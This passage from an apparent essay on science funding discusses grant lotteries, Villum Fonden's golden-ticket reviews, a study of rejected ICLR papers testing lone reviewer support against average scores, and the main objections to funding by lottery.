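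The appointment raised the number of papers by an estimated 39% and the number in the most cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also took up new topics more often and produced more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. One would expect both more hits and more flops from people taking bigger risks.

However, the institute tries to pick scientists who are about to do something remarkable, and matching on past records can't fully correct for that. It also gives them money and prestige along with its patience, so a test would have to vary one of these at a time. Azoulay has proposed a test in which the NIH would promise randomly chosen R01 holders between one and five extra years of funding and change nothing else. In another, the NIH would tell randomly chosen grant holders that their renewal applications must contain no preliminary data, so that they could start work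 on ideas they couldn't prove quickly.

Generous grants don't always lead scientists to take more risks. Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022) quotes the abstract of a study by Veugelers and colleagues, which found no significant increase in risk-taking among senior scientists who won the council's long grants. Early-career winners did take more risks than applicants who failed at the second stage, but some of those applicants had become more cautious after losing. The council also selects winners through conventional panels, which may have favored applicants who were good at appearing safe.

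### The Villum Experiment

The Danish foundation Villum Fonden changed both how reviewers choose proposals and what they look for. In its Villum Experiment, 21 scientists with no connection to Danish institutions judge anonymous proposals (*Villum Experiment selection process*). Three of them rate each proposal independently, and the panel never meets. Staff and board advisers look at CVs only at the end, to disqualify applicants who fail a final check.

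The review form for Villum Fonden's *Villum Experiment* covers originality, potential impact and whether the idea is unlikely to suit an ordinary programme. Each reviewer may also cast one decisive vote, often called a golden ticket, for a "truly extraordinary" application. The foundation tries to fund every application that gets one, whatever the other two reviewers think.

The form also asks reviewers how confident they are, and the foundation uses the answers to break ties. This could work against the programme's purpose. A reviewer will usually be less confident about a very unfamiliar idea, so the stranger of two equally rated proposals will tend to lose.

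Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, points out that Villum's reviewers may waste a ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway, because they vote before they know what the others think. If they voted after a discussion, they could choose better, but they might abandon a proposal on learning that everyone else disliked it. Either way, few projects are funded only because of a ticket, so a funder would need many years to find out whether tickets work.

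So far the published evidence is mostly about how recipients experience the grants. For *Fun and less fun funding*, Kjær and Høg (2023) interviewed 24 people, all of whom had won grants, and found that they thought research under Villum's conditions was more fun than research on mainstream grants.

### Runners-up against golden tickets

A golden ticket is useful only if a lone enthusiastic reviewer knows something that the panel's average score doesn't reflect. Wang tested this in September 2026 using 10,625 rejections between 2017 and 2024 from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for rejected papers.

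Wang imagined that the conference had 10% more places and tried several rules for filling them from the rejected papers. One rule chose the papers with the highest average scores. Another favoured papers with lone support, measured as the gap between a paper's highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for its average and its number of reviewers. If one paper scored 8, 3 and 3 and another scored 6, 5 and 5, the lone-support rule would favour the first, while the average-score rule would favour the second.

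The table compares each rule's picks with a random draw from the rejected papers, by how their citations over two years ranked among all submissions from the same year.

| Rule | Difference from a lottery, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 (could be chance) |
| Strongest lone support | −1.1 (could be chance) |

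The runners-up therefore beat the papers with lone support by 7.75 points. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because Wang deliberately removed the average from the lone-support measure, and a real reviewer with one ticket would be unlikely to ignore a proposal's overall quality. A fairer test compared 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who rated it good enough to accept. The difference was 0.2 points, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way. Having such a reviewer seems to have added little or nothing to what the average already showed.

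That is a real blow to the idea that averages bury hidden gems, and to the biomedical scientists who preferred projects that divide reviewers. Whether it carries over to actual golden tickets depends on several assumptions:

- **Scores stand in for tickets.** Nobody in the data had a ticket to spend. A reviewer who may cast only one vote in a whole round might use knowledge that never shows up in a score.
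- **Citations come soon enough.** Very novel papers tend to get their credit late, and a two-year count would miss much of it.
- **The average result is what matters.** Ten papers at the 60th percentile beat one at the 100th and nine at the 50th, by 60 to 55, even if the one at the top founded a new field. Wang acknowledges that the study can't rule out an advantage among rare successes.
- **The missing papers are like the rest.** Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejections.
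- **Papers are like proposals.** A conference reviewer sees results, whereas a grant reviewer has to imagine them.

Wang also cites a study of ARPA-E, the US government's agency for experimental energy technology, whose programme directors can overrule their reviewers. They tended to pick proposals that reviewers disagreed about, and short-term performance was not significantly worse as a result. The directors saw far more than scores, so their record tests human discretion more directly. It doesn't show that their choices were better than the runners-up would have been.

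### Objections and replies

Critics of lotteries argue that funders should be able to give reasons for how they spend other people's money. At a Volkswagen Foundation conference in 2022, some researchers who study peer review warned that lotteries would make decisions arbitrary. Defenders reply that close decisions are already partly arbitrary and that a funder who uses a draw admits this. In the Austrian survey, 81% of winners and 57% of unfunded applicants accepted the lottery for 1000 Ideas, though fewer than a third of the unfunded applicants responded. A reviewer could use a golden ticket to help a friend or promote a favourite subject. Villum's reviewers have to explain their vote in writing, however, and anonymous proposals make it harder to favour a friend.

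Lotteries may also encourage people to submit more proposals and polish them less, because every proposal above the quality threshold has the same chance. Applications to the British Academy rose by about 70%. But 69% of New Zealand applicants said the lottery had not changed their approach, and 75% said it had not changed the time they spent. The Austrian fund limits repeat entries by allowing only proposals that lost in the draw to be resubmitted in the next round. AI may make the problem worse. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5% of proposals now fall below a 70% quality threshold, down from about 20%, and link this to AI-assisted writing. They see this as an argument for lotteries, since reviewers can no longer tell the proposals apart, but it could equally be an argument for screening proposals without regard to how well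 they are written.

About half of the Austrian applicants surveyed thought a lottery made weaker projects more likely to win. In Experiment!, 60% of the jury's choices and 60% of the lottery's choices led to publications. But if each group had about 70 projects, chance could hide a true difference of around 16 percentage points, and publication rates are a poor measure of breakthroughs. Evidence from the NIH is also reassuring. Its heart and lung institute used 2009 stimulus money to fund 165 grants that had missed the usual cutoff, and Wang reports that their citation impact per dollar was not detectably different from that of 458 grants that had met it.

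The most serious objection is that a lottery ignores what reviewers know about the proposals. Wang's results support this objection, since choosing by average score found better papers than a draw did, even among rejects. But that draw included every rejected paper, whereas most funders draw only from proposals that have passed a screen. The loss should be smallest in a narrow band around the funding line, where the Swiss use chance, and largest with a low bar like the British Academy's. But a low bar also gives novel proposals their best chance of entering the draw.

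A funder could estimate what it loses by screening proposals if it also funded a random sample of those it rejected. If it funded 20 of them each year alongside its usual choices, after ten years it would have results from 200 rejected projects and could check whether the novel ones did better than reviewers had expected. None of the programmes described here does this. Their lotteries include only proposals that passed the screen, so the results cannot show how the rejected ones would have done.
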